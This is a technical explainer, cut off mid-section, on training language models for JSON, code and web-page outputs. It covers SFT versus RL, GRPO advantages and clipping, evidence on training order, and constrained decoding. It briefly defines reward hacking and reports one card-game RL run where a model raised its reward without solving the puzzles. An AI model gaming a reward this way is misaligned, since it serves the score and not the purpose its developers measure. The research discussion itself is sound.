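# Reinforcement Learning After Supervised Fine-Tuning for Structured and Executable Outputs

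## Background: outputs a program must accept, and two ways to train for them

Much of the text that language models produce now goes to other software before any person sees it. An accounting program reads an invoice that a model has turned into labelled fields, a database runs a query that a model wrote, and a browser displays a page that a model coded. To make a model do such work reliably, developers often train it in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, an automatic procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with a higher reward more likely. Researchers disagree on whether both stages are necessary and on what the reward should measure. Most of the evidence dates from 2025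 and 2026, and much of it comes from single training runs, so it is often unclear whether the results would repeat.

Structured output is text that must follow a fixed grammar or schema so that a program can read it. A schema is a formal list of the fields, types and nesting that the output must have. The usual example of structured output is JSON, which writes data as named fields inside braces. Executable output is text that a machine runs or renders, such as a database query, a program or a web page. A single answer can be both structured and executable.

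### How one request can fail

Suppose a teacher asks a lesson-building tool for a five-question quiz page about the planets. The tool passes the request to a model and requires a JSON object in return. One field holds the questions, each with its answer options and the number of the correct option. Another field holds the HTML and JavaScript code of the page. The answer can fail at several levels:

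- It does not parse. The model forgets to escape a quotation mark inside the page code, the JSON parser stops there, and the tool has nothing to show.
- It parses but breaks the schema. The field for the correct option contains the word "Jupiter" where the schema requires a number.
- It fits the schema but crashes. The script calls a function that it never defines, and the browser shows an empty box.
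- It runs but gives a wrong result. The page marks Venus as the largest planet, or adds two points for one right answer.
- It gives right results but is unpleasant or impossible to use. On a phone the "Next" button lies underneath a picture, or a stray tap wipes the score.

Validity means an output passes the parser, schema check, compiler or renderer. A quiz that loads without error is therefore valid even if it marks Venus as the largest planet. Interaction quality is how well an output works when someone uses it: controls respond, state such as the running score stays consistent, and the user can finish the task. Wrong results and poor interaction can overlap, since a "Next" button that does nothing is arguably both.

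Other kinds of output must meet a similar series of requirements. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) trains models to draw flowcharts of company procedures. It describes successive points of failure: malformed text, a failed parse, a failed translation into the diagram format, and a schema violation. For diagrams that avoid these failures, it distinguishes syntactic quality (the diagram obeys the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (a person can follow it) and semantic quality (it matches the procedure in the request).

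Strong models now pass the lower levels most of the time but still fail at the higher ones. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a checked reference. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, passed the schema 99.3% of the time, but it got only 79.8% of individual values exactly right and only 46.9% of its answers were fully correct. Some of that gap comes from strict marking, which counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American" and also rejects correct values in the wrong order. But some of it is plain error that no schema check can catch. In an example from Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, a user asks for a 30-minute meeting and the model returns a well-formed calendar entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept. Ray sorts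 errors by level because the remedies differ. Asking the model again can repair malformed JSON, but when a wrong answer is well formed, nothing prompts the software to ask again.

The gap is wider for web pages. In *I-WebGenBench*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models for interactive scientific demonstrations and measured separately whether each page built and whether it responded to clicks, slider movements and typed input. Across five subject areas, GPT-5.4 had build rates of 98 to 100% and interaction rates of 48 to 66%. Qwen-3.5, a model from Alibaba, had build rates of 93 to 100% but interaction rates of only 12 to 19%. The interaction test was lenient, since it counted any change in the page's structure as a response, whether or not the change was correct.

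*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, using a software agent to run a list of tests on each page. On 149 ordinary web tasks, about 30% of the pages from Claude Sonnet 4 failed to build, 13% built but completed none of the task, 22% completed part of it and 35% completed all of it. One defect can cause many tests to fail. If the quiz's "Start" button does nothing, every later step also fails, so *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) counts only the first failed action on each page. Clicks make up the largest share of those first failures, mostly because they are the most common action in the tests.

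### Supervised fine-tuning and its blind spot

SFT needs pairs of a request $x$ and a good output $y$, which people or a stronger model have written. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over all pairs, the form in which *CogDual* (2025), a paper on models that play characters, gives it. Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

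This suits learning a format, because braces, field names and opening tags recur across examples and the model gets a correction at every position. But the formula has no term for the artifact as a whole. Suppose the model gives the example's token a probability of 0.5 at two places in the quiz page, one a word in a code comment and the other the variable name in the line that adds up the score. Both add 0.69 to the loss, though only the variable name can break the quiz. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on mathematical training by the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes the general comparison in a table of training methods. SFT multiplies the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) by a constant 1, whereas RL methods multiply it by a quantity that depends on the reward.

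SFT also gives no credit for a working page that differs from the example. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the SFT gradient as an RL gradient whose reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when the model's output is identical to the example and 0 otherwise. A flawless quiz that names its score variable "points" where the example uses "score" therefore gets a reward of 0.

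SFT also creates a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens in an example. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake takes it somewhere the examples never covered, and more errors tend to follow. Jiang and colleagues connect this to behaviour cloning, the older practice of training a machine to copy an expert's actions, which suffers from the same compounding of errors. Rombach and colleagues go further and say that imitation cannot push a model towards outputs better than its demonstrations. That is probably too strong as a strict rule, since a model trained on examples of uneven quality may well do better than the average example, although the loss does not specifically encourage this.

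### Reinforcement learning: sample, score, update

RL puts a score in the place of the example. The aim is to maximise the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

where the model itself now samples the output $y$. The training program draws outputs from the model, scores them, changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, and starts again with the changed model. The scorer can be a parser, a script that presses the page's buttons, or another model that looks at the result. It can be nearly anything that returns a number, because the gradient of this objective is the expected value of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The training program has to differentiate the model's own probabilities and nothing else. It treats the browser as a sealed box.

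This freedom has drawbacks. For a page of 3,000 tokens, SFT supplies 3,000 targets, whereas a pass-or-fail reward supplies one bit for the whole page. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu et al., 2025) lists this sparse signal among the reasons RL is less efficient than SFT. A scorer with gaps also allows reward hacking, in which the model raises the reward without serving the purpose the reward was meant to measure.

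### GRPO, term by term

Several algorithms can carry out the update. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it: GRPO samples several outputs to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to the saving in memory, and adds that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt, because an output's standing depends entirely on its neighbours. GRPO maximises

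$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right],$$

where $J_i$ is the contribution of output number $i$, an average over its tokens:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\big(m_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big), \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

For each prompt, a frozen copy of the current model, called the "old" model, generates a group of $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question, and Yin and colleagues used 8.

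$A_i$ is the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse than its group an output scored:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the output gets the same advantage, so training on a successful quiz page reinforces its useless comments along with its working code.

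$\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio, $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ divided by the old model's probability for the same token. It starts at 1. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates from one batch of outputs, and the ratio measures how far the model has moved from the old model that generated them.

Clipping limits that movement. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a negative advantage, the cut-off is 0.8. Because the formula takes a minimum, the gradient can still correct a token that an update has moved in the wrong direction. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that clipping also slows the growth of rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to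 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token with probability 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO raises the upper bound to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room. Clipping has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then still 1. One update per batch is the default in the library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, and DeepSeekMath's own run also used it.

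$D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). It keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one SFT produced. If $q$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, then $D = q - \log q - 1$, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If training has halved a token's probability, $q$ is 2 and $D$ is about 0.31. DeepSeekMath set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.04. Many trainers have since dropped the penalty. Hugging Face sets $\beta$ to 0 by default, and DAPO omits the term because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. DAPO's argument comes from work on mathematics problems. For structured output, SFT may have just taught the model a format, and without the penalty only the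 reward keeps the model from losing it.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over an output's tokens. It has drawn criticism because it penalizes each token of a long broken page less than each token of a short broken one. Yin and colleagues describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the factor.

Another variant, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO; Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), computes one length-adjusted ratio per output and clips whole outputs, because the reward also applies to the whole output. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the clipping accounts for most of GSPO's effect, since training curves with and without the ratio were nearly identical in a test on one 30-billion-parameter model.

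### Four quiz pages

For example, a simple scorer could grade a group of four outputs for the quiz request, giving 0 to a page that does not parse, 0.2 to one that parses but does not work, and 1 to one that works.

| Quiz page | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: does not parse | 0 | −0.35 | −0.79 |
| B: parses, crashes on loading | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| C: parses, "Start" does nothing | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
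| D: works | 1 | +0.65 | +1.47 |

The mean is 0.35, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.59. Dividing that sum by 3 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.443. Each advantage is the difference from the mean divided by 0.443. Some software divides the sum by 4 instead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.384 and somewhat larger advantages in the same order. Pages B and C are valid JSON but still receive negative advantages, because page D raises the mean above their scores.

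Now suppose the four rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 0.2. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the page that parses but crashes has an advantage of +1.5, slightly more than the working page earned in the table. GRPO rewards an output for being better than the rest of its group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of the difference. This can be useful early in training, when parsing at all is progress. It can also magnify trivial differences between nearly equal outputs, so Dr. GRPO drops the division.

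If all four pages score the same, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its statement of GRPO. The group then contributes no reward gradient, whether the pages are all perfect or all broken. Its only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if the trainer has kept it.

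How often this happens depends on the model's success rate. With a pass-or-fail reward and a model that produces a working page once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success and are wasted. At a success rate of 30%, that falls to about 6%. Much of the case for SFT before RL is that a model that almost never produces an acceptable page has almost nothing to learn from. Rewards with more gradations than pass and fail also help, as do larger groups, although larger groups take more compute.

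Groups whose outputs all succeed or all fail also harm the rest of the batch. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that they make the batch's gradient smaller and more sensitive to noise. DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, discards these groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. When DAPO's developers added this to their other changes, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling required more sampling and improved the training objective but not the accuracy on the task. So although uniform groups are useless to GRPO, filtering them out does not reliably give a better model. Hugging Face's library logs their share during training, so a developer can at least notice the problem.

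### The choices in dispute

Jiang and colleagues find that developers usually apply SFT and RL in sequence. Tsai and colleagues did so with Qwen 2.5 14B. For the RL stage, they used PPO with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small added matrix product instead. The share of the model's ordinary web pages that failed to build fell from 56% after SFT to 36% after RL, and task accuracy rose from 26% to 42%. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate slides and interactive lessons, trained in the same order. It states that "SFT teaches the contracts" and leaves composition and interactivity to RL. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.8 on a web-page test after SFT and 61.7 after RL.

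Other developers use little or no SFT for the task and apply RL to a released model that has already been trained to follow instructions. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports RL on a released Qwen model with only 640 requests, most of them for games. The model's total score on small browser games rose from 68.8 to 75.3, and the model also improved on conventional web pages. Rombach and colleagues tested both routes and found that Llama 3.1 8B needed SFT first, while Qwen 2.5 14B largely did not.

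A developer can also skip RL and instead collect better examples for SFT, write a better prompt, or use constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break a given grammar. These methods may be enough for simple formats. In Ray's calendar test, a model with just 1.5 billion parameters and an ordinary prompt returned valid JSON in all 200 cases, and 91.5% of its entries were correct.

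## Does supervised fine-tuning have to come first?

The dispute is over whether to add an SFT stage, on examples of the task itself, before RL begins. Both sides start from a model that has already been trained. A released "base" model has learned from a huge amount of public text, including plenty of JSON and HTML. An "instruct" model has also gone through its maker's SFT on following instructions.

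Advocates of supervised fine-tuning before RL often say only that it helps. This can mean that fewer RL runs break down, that RL reaches a given score sooner, or that RL ends at a higher score. These effects may not occur together; for example, fine-tuning could prevent breakdowns but lower the final score.

### The case for SFT first

GRPO needs contrast, meaning at least one pass and at least one failure in a group. If each output passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of $G$ outputs has this contrast is

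$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight and a pass-or-fail reward, this gives:

| Outputs that pass | Groups with any contrast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 60% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

With a 1% pass rate, the trainer has to generate about 104 outputs to get one usable group. With a 60% pass rate, it needs about eight. If a short SFT stage can raise the pass rate that far, it soon saves more compute than it uses. This suggests using SFT to teach the format and then RL to improve the content, as CogEvol does in its two stages.

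The arithmetic overstates the case somewhat because it treats all prompts as equally hard. If 60% of quiz requests always succeed and the other 40% never do, the average pass rate is 60%, but no group contains both successes and failures. Partial credit and larger groups help. Even at a 1% pass rate, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one success. RL from a weak starting model is therefore possible but takes a lot of compute.

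*Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) applied the two-stage recipe to two programming languages with little public code: Julia, used for scientific computing, and Ballerina, used for network services. Larger models wrote solutions to programming exercises, and the researchers kept only the solutions that passed every test, fewer than 1,000 per language. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these solutions and then ran GRPO on about 500 problems, with a reward that depended mostly on the share of tests passed. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved on its first try.

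| Stage | Julia, easier test | Julia, harder test | Ballerina, easier test | Ballerina, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 44.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| After SFT | 57.9 | 18.8 | 56.0 | 9.9 |
| After SFT and RL | 68.6 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 25.0 |

The errors changed as expected from the division of labour. On the easier Julia test, programs with syntax or compilation errors fell from 45.9% to 0.6% after SFT, while programs that ran but gave a wrong output rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. The model had learned to write Julia but now made logical mistakes. RL reduced wrong outputs only slightly, to 26.4%, and most of its improvement came from fewer crashes. This breakdown gives a final score of 63.5%, whereas the main results give 68.6%, so RL may have added closer to 6 points than 11 on this test.

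The better argument for SFT comes from Ballerina. If all problems were equally hard, about 30% of groups of eight would contain both passing and failing outputs at a pass rate of 4.4%, compared with 99% at a pass rate of 56%. Samaraweera and colleagues call SFT essential for a language this rare. That is plausible, but their comparison runs used only Julia.

Even for Julia, the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT. When the researchers ran GRPO directly on the released model, the reward was more erratic, especially on hard problems. But that run drew problems at random from a wide range of difficulty, while the main run used problems near the limit of the model's ability, and the researchers give no final score for the run without SFT. The choice of problems clearly mattered, because when they kept the SFT stage but used random problems, the model finished at 52.2%, below the 57.9%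 it had reached before RL. They also cite the Agnostics project, which trained the same Qwen3-8B on Julia with RL alone and reached 61% on the easier test and 25% on the harder one, both higher than with SFT alone. A model that already solves 44% of the easier problems can evidently start RL without SFT.

A malformed output wastes more when each attempt is slow or difficult to run. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates apps by tapping, swiping and typing, mostly on physical phones with real accounts. The software that controls the phones uses one fixed format for both executing actions and recording demonstrations, so a model that imitates the demonstrations should learn the format along with common app functions and the usual routes through them. One round of RL then improves individual decisions, and another improves performance on whole tasks. Each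 attempt occupies a phone and can be interrupted by a captcha, an expired login or a payment check, so there is good reason to teach the action format before RL begins. The finished model completed 72.0% of tasks on the developers' own real-device test and 78.9% on AndroidWorld, a public test in a simulated environment. These scores reflect all the training stages together and do not isolate the contribution of SFT.

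The clearest failure of RL without SFT comes from a card game in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025). Models received four playing cards and had to answer in a JSON-like format, with fields for the cards, their values and a formula that uses each value once to make 24. Without SFT, RL hardly converged. The models followed the instructions so poorly that nearly all their outputs got low scores, and training became unstable. In one RL-only run, the reward rose while the success rate stayed low, so the model had found a way to earn reward without solving the puzzles.

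Jin and colleagues also ran GRPO for 400 steps on Qwen-2.5-7B without SFT and tested the model more widely. Its scores on mathematics competitions rose slightly. Its score on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fell from 33.9% to 15.2%, and its score on a safety test fell from 74.5% to 6.5%. Guessing would give about 25% on GPQA, so the model had probably stopped answering in a format that could be scored. With SFT first, the same model scored 33.9% on GPQA and 72.9% on the safety test after RL, although the researchers used a different RL algorithm.

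### The case for starting with RL

If the released model already produces the format often enough, RL has both successes and failures to learn from at its first step, and SFT helps less. SFT may also do harm, because it trains the model to copy every habit of the examples, including the bad ones. The usual precedent for skipping SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, quote DeepSeek's description of "a pure reinforcement learning process" that used no supervised data.

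*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) offers a closer test for structured output. It describes FactAgent, which answers questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. At every step the model must write one JSON object that runs a search, stores facts or gives the final answer. The prompt contains the schema and a worked example, and with it the released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers 34.9% of questions correctly without further training. For the version with SFT, the model was trained on 600 of its own attempts, all of which reached the right answer and followed the schema strictly.

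SFT lowered the score to 32.3%, and RL then raised it to 49.5%. RL applied directly to the released model, without SFT, reached 51.2%. The tests contain more than 51,000 questions, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain the 1.7-point gap, but a second training run might well shift either score by a point or two. The developers treat the two results as comparable.

The developers found a clearer difference in reliability. Direct RL sometimes collapsed partway through training, after which the model wrote garbled JSON that the search software could not execute. This never happened when training started from the SFT checkpoint. The developers do not report how many runs collapsed, and the score of 51.2% comes from a run that did not. A run took about 32 hours on eight GPUs, so even an occasional collapse almost certainly wastes more compute than SFT on 600 examples requires.

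Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) found in *VideoAuto-R1* that SFT did lasting damage. They trained models to answer questions about videos in a fixed layout: a first answer in a box, reasoning between tags, and a second boxed answer. A carefully written prompt was enough to produce this layout, so SFT wasn't needed to teach it. They still tried SFT in early experiments, using reasoning traces from an earlier project.

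| Training of Qwen2.5-VL | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

On all three tests, the model trained with SFT and then RL scored lower than the model trained with neither. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the SFT traces. If they are right, the experiment shows that poor examples can do damage that later RL fails to repair, but not what good examples would have done. FactAgent's examples came from the model itself and lowered its score by 2.6 points before RL, while Liu and colleagues' examples came from outside the model and lowered scores by up to 5.9 points. Perhaps training on text unlike a model's own writing does more harm, but two studies of such different tasks cannot establish that.

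SFT can also damage a model that already writes good code. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 35,000 Python examples, and its average score on four programming tests fell from 51.8% to 43.9%. On HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, its score fell from 82.9% to 68.3%. Five published variants of SFT also lowered the average. Only the researchers' own method raised it, to about 55%. They did not follow this experiment with RL, so it does not show whether RL could reverse the damage.

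Developers can also run SFT after RL. Agarwal and colleagues trained a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn loosely written documents, such as manufacturing records, into JSON that fits a given schema. They ran RL on 20,000 samples, then SFT on 10,000. They reasoned that RL teaches the general skill but can miss rare cases, such as odd field names and unusual data types, which explicit examples can cover. Another advantage of this order is that no later stage can erode the format.

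Agarwal and colleagues' model filled 62.4% of fields correctly on average across 6,500 test documents, compared with 41.4% for DeepSeek R1, which is more than 400 times larger but had no special training on these documents. They did not test the usual order, SFT before RL, or either stage alone. Their result shows that RL followed by SFT can produce a working model, but it gives no reason to prefer that order.

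### How much SFT

If both too little and too much SFT cause trouble, the best amount should be somewhere in between. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *SPEAR*, using Qwen3-4B and 7,500 mathematics problems. They used some of the problems for SFT on a larger model's worked solutions and the rest for RL, varying the split in steps of 10%. The final score was highest with 30% of the problems used for SFT and gradually declined above that share.

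Li and colleagues suggest that heavier SFT makes the model overfit to the larger model's answers and explore less during RL. But moving problems into SFT also left fewer for RL, which had 5,250 problems with 30% in SFT and would have had 1,500 with 80%. The decline could therefore come from too little RL, and an experiment that held the RL problems fixed would settle the question. The task also required little more format than two pairs of tags, so the 30% figure is not a good guide for JSON or web pages. SFT on fewer than 1,000 examples was enough to steady the format in FactAgent and to nearly eliminate syntax errors in Samaraweera and colleagues' study.

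Jin and colleagues studied the same question by saving the model at many points during SFT and starting RL from each. In their card game, the Llama model stopped making format errors after about 50 checkpoints, yet SFT normally continued for many hundreds more. To see what else the model was learning, they tested it under a changed rule. Jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the changed rule. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked around checkpoint 140 and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. The loss on held-out examples of the training task, which usually rises when a model overfits, never rose.

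RL recovered part of the lost ability, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the puzzles under the training rule. Jin and colleagues explain these limits by arguing that RL needs both successes and failures. The contrast table shows an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. At a pass rate of 80%, 83% of groups of eight outputs would still contain both. The main experiments used PPO, which does not compare outputs in groups, so the formula does not apply directly. Still, a shortage of contrast is unlikely to be the whole reason that later checkpoints responded badly to RL.

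A second series, with Qwen and GRPO, shows that checkpoints with the same score can respond very differently to RL. The model solved 14.1% of puzzles under the changed rule at both checkpoint 800 and checkpoint 1,500. RL raised the first score to 19.7% and lowered the second to 7.7%. The test had only 234 puzzles, so differences of two or three points mean little, but a twelve-point gap is hard to attribute to test noise. The best result after RL only matched the score of checkpoint 100 before any RL, so for this skill, stopping SFT early worked as well as running it longer and then repairing the damage with RL.

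### When a good SFT score misleads

RL can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose SFT has left a model with one way of writing a quiz page. The eight pages in a group then share the same structure and probably the same bugs, and a better design that the model might once have tried never appears. Some narrowing is welcome in structured output, because required syntax such as a closing brace has no useful alternatives, but it becomes a problem when the content narrows along with the format.

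Wang and colleagues measured this by letting models attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and recording the average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once. One of the methods they tested, DFT, multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token, to avoid forcing unlikely text on the model. But this gives more weight to tokens that are already likely, and training then makes them likelier, which increases their weight again. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raised average accuracy from 21.0% to 35.9% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once from 64.1% to 53.9%, so the model became more reliable on a smaller set of problems.

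Their method, PriFT, takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model, so changes to the model during SFT cannot affect the token weights. One version weights each token by its probability, and the other keeps or drops each token according to its rank among the alternatives. The researchers then ran the same RL procedure, DAPO, from several SFT checkpoints of Qwen3-8B-Base. All figures are percentages, averaged over five mathematics tests.

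| SFT method | Accuracy before RL | Solved at least once in 16, before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2 | 55.0 | 42.7 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 57.4 | 39.6 |
| PriFT, weights | 36.7 | 63.8 | 46.2 |
| PriFT, keep or drop | 39.2 | 65.6 | 47.7 |

DFT led ordinary SFT by 13 points before RL but trailed it by 3 afterward, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the higher score would have picked the worse starting point for RL. Picking only by the number of problems solved at least once would have led to the same choice, because DFT was ahead on that measure too.

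The gap between the two measures is a better predictor of the gain from RL. It shows how many problems the model can solve but usually doesn't, and these are roughly the problems RL can improve on. The gap was 32 points for ordinary SFT, about 27 and 26 for the two versions of PriFT, and 21 for DFT. The gains from RL followed the same order, at 19.5, 9.6, 8.4 and 3.3 points. The order also held on a second model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is only a hint, since there were four checkpoints per model and the results come from mathematics. But a developer can easily measure the gap before running RL by sampling 16 pages per request from each candidate checkpoint.

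These results rank ways of doing SFT but don't show whether to do it at all. The released model scored 29.9% before any fine-tuning, more than it did after ordinary SFT, and it solved 66.4% of problems at least once. By the same reasoning, it should have been a promising starting point for RL, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

### Stability, speed and final score

The claim that SFT stabilises RL is best supported, because training broke down without it for both the search agent and the card game. The claim that SFT speeds learning rests mainly on the contrast arithmetic. Samaraweera and colleagues report that their whole pipeline cost $54, against $320 for the Agnostics project's RL, but the two projects also differed in training problems and hardware. A fair measure of speed would compare the total compute, including SFT, needed to reach the same score from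 each starting point.

The evidence conflicts on whether starting with SFT improves the final score. For Julia, SFT followed by RL beat the Agnostics project's RL-only model by 7.6 points on the easier test and 14.2 on the harder one, though the same differences in training between the projects apply here. The search agent and the video model did better without SFT. Whether SFT helps probably depends on the starting model's ability and the quality of the examples. This is consistent with Rombach and colleagues' result on process models, where a Llama model needed SFT and a larger Qwen model largely did not.

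One experiment could tell the three claims apart. It would take a single released model and a single structured task, and begin RL from three points: the released model, the same model after SFT on a few hundred of its own successful outputs, and the same model after SFT on as many outputs from a stronger model. The RL problems and the reward would be identical, and every run would continue until its score stopped rising. The researchers would then report:

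- the share of runs that collapse, which tests whether SFT stabilises;
- the total compute that the surviving runs need to reach a fixed score, which tests whether SFT speeds learning;
- the score at which the surviving runs level off, which tests whether SFT raises the final level.

The experiment would need many runs. If one direct RL run in five collapses, five runs have a 33% chance of including no collapse, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A comparison with one run per starting point can hardly detect a difference in how often runs collapse, which is the effect with the best evidence so far.

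A test of the two views would also need models of different ability, because the views differ on stronger models. If a model passes 1% of the time, SFT should save a great deal of compute under either view. If it passes 60% of the time, SFT should at most prevent some collapses if the case for starting with RL is right, but should also raise the final score if the case for SFT first is right.

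## The case for doing without reinforcement learning

Some developers skip RL. They use constrained decoding to guarantee valid output as the model generates it, and rely on good examples for quality. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) proposed dropping SFT as well and using only a parser and a prompt. This approach is attractive because RL is expensive, and a parser can enforce syntax such as closing braces without it.

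### How constrained decoding works

The software that does this, usually known as an engine, works in a loop:

1. It compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every acceptable string.
2. A parser reads the text so far and keeps track of its state, for example "inside the list of questions, after a comma".
3. The engine checks the model's vocabulary against that state and forbids every token after which no valid output would be possible.
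4. It sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples a token, advances the parser and returns to step 2. The marker that ends the output is allowed only once the object is complete.

Let $p_t(v)$ be the model's own probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and let $M_t$ be the set of allowed tokens there. The mask changes the probability of an allowed token to

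$$\tilde{p}_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in M_t} p_t(u).$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $Z_t$ the feasible mass, meaning the probability that the model would sample an allowed token without constraints.

Suppose the quiz tool asks which planet is the largest. The options are 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Jupiter and 3 for Mars. The schema requires one field, "correct", with a whole number from 0 to 3. To keep the example short, the opening `{"correct":` counts as a single token, and the model always stops after the closing brace.

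| Position | Model's probabilities | Feasible mass | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `The` 0.50, `{"correct":` 0.30, `Jupiter` 0.20 | 0.30 | `{"correct":` 1 |
| 2 | `"Jupiter"` 0.60, `2` 0.24, `0` 0.12, `1` 0.03, `3` 0.01 | 0.40 | `2` 0.60, `0` 0.30, `1` 0.075, `3` 0.025 |
| 3 | `}` 0.90, `,` 0.10 | 0.90 | `}` 1 |

Without the mask, the model writes a valid object 10.8% of the time (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.90) and the correct one 6.5% of the time. With the mask, every object is valid and 60% are correct.

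### What the guarantee leaves out

A mask cannot prevent a wrong value of the right type, and in the example 40% of the valid objects name the wrong planet. The highest value accuracy that Singh and colleagues measured was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text scanned from documents and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts.

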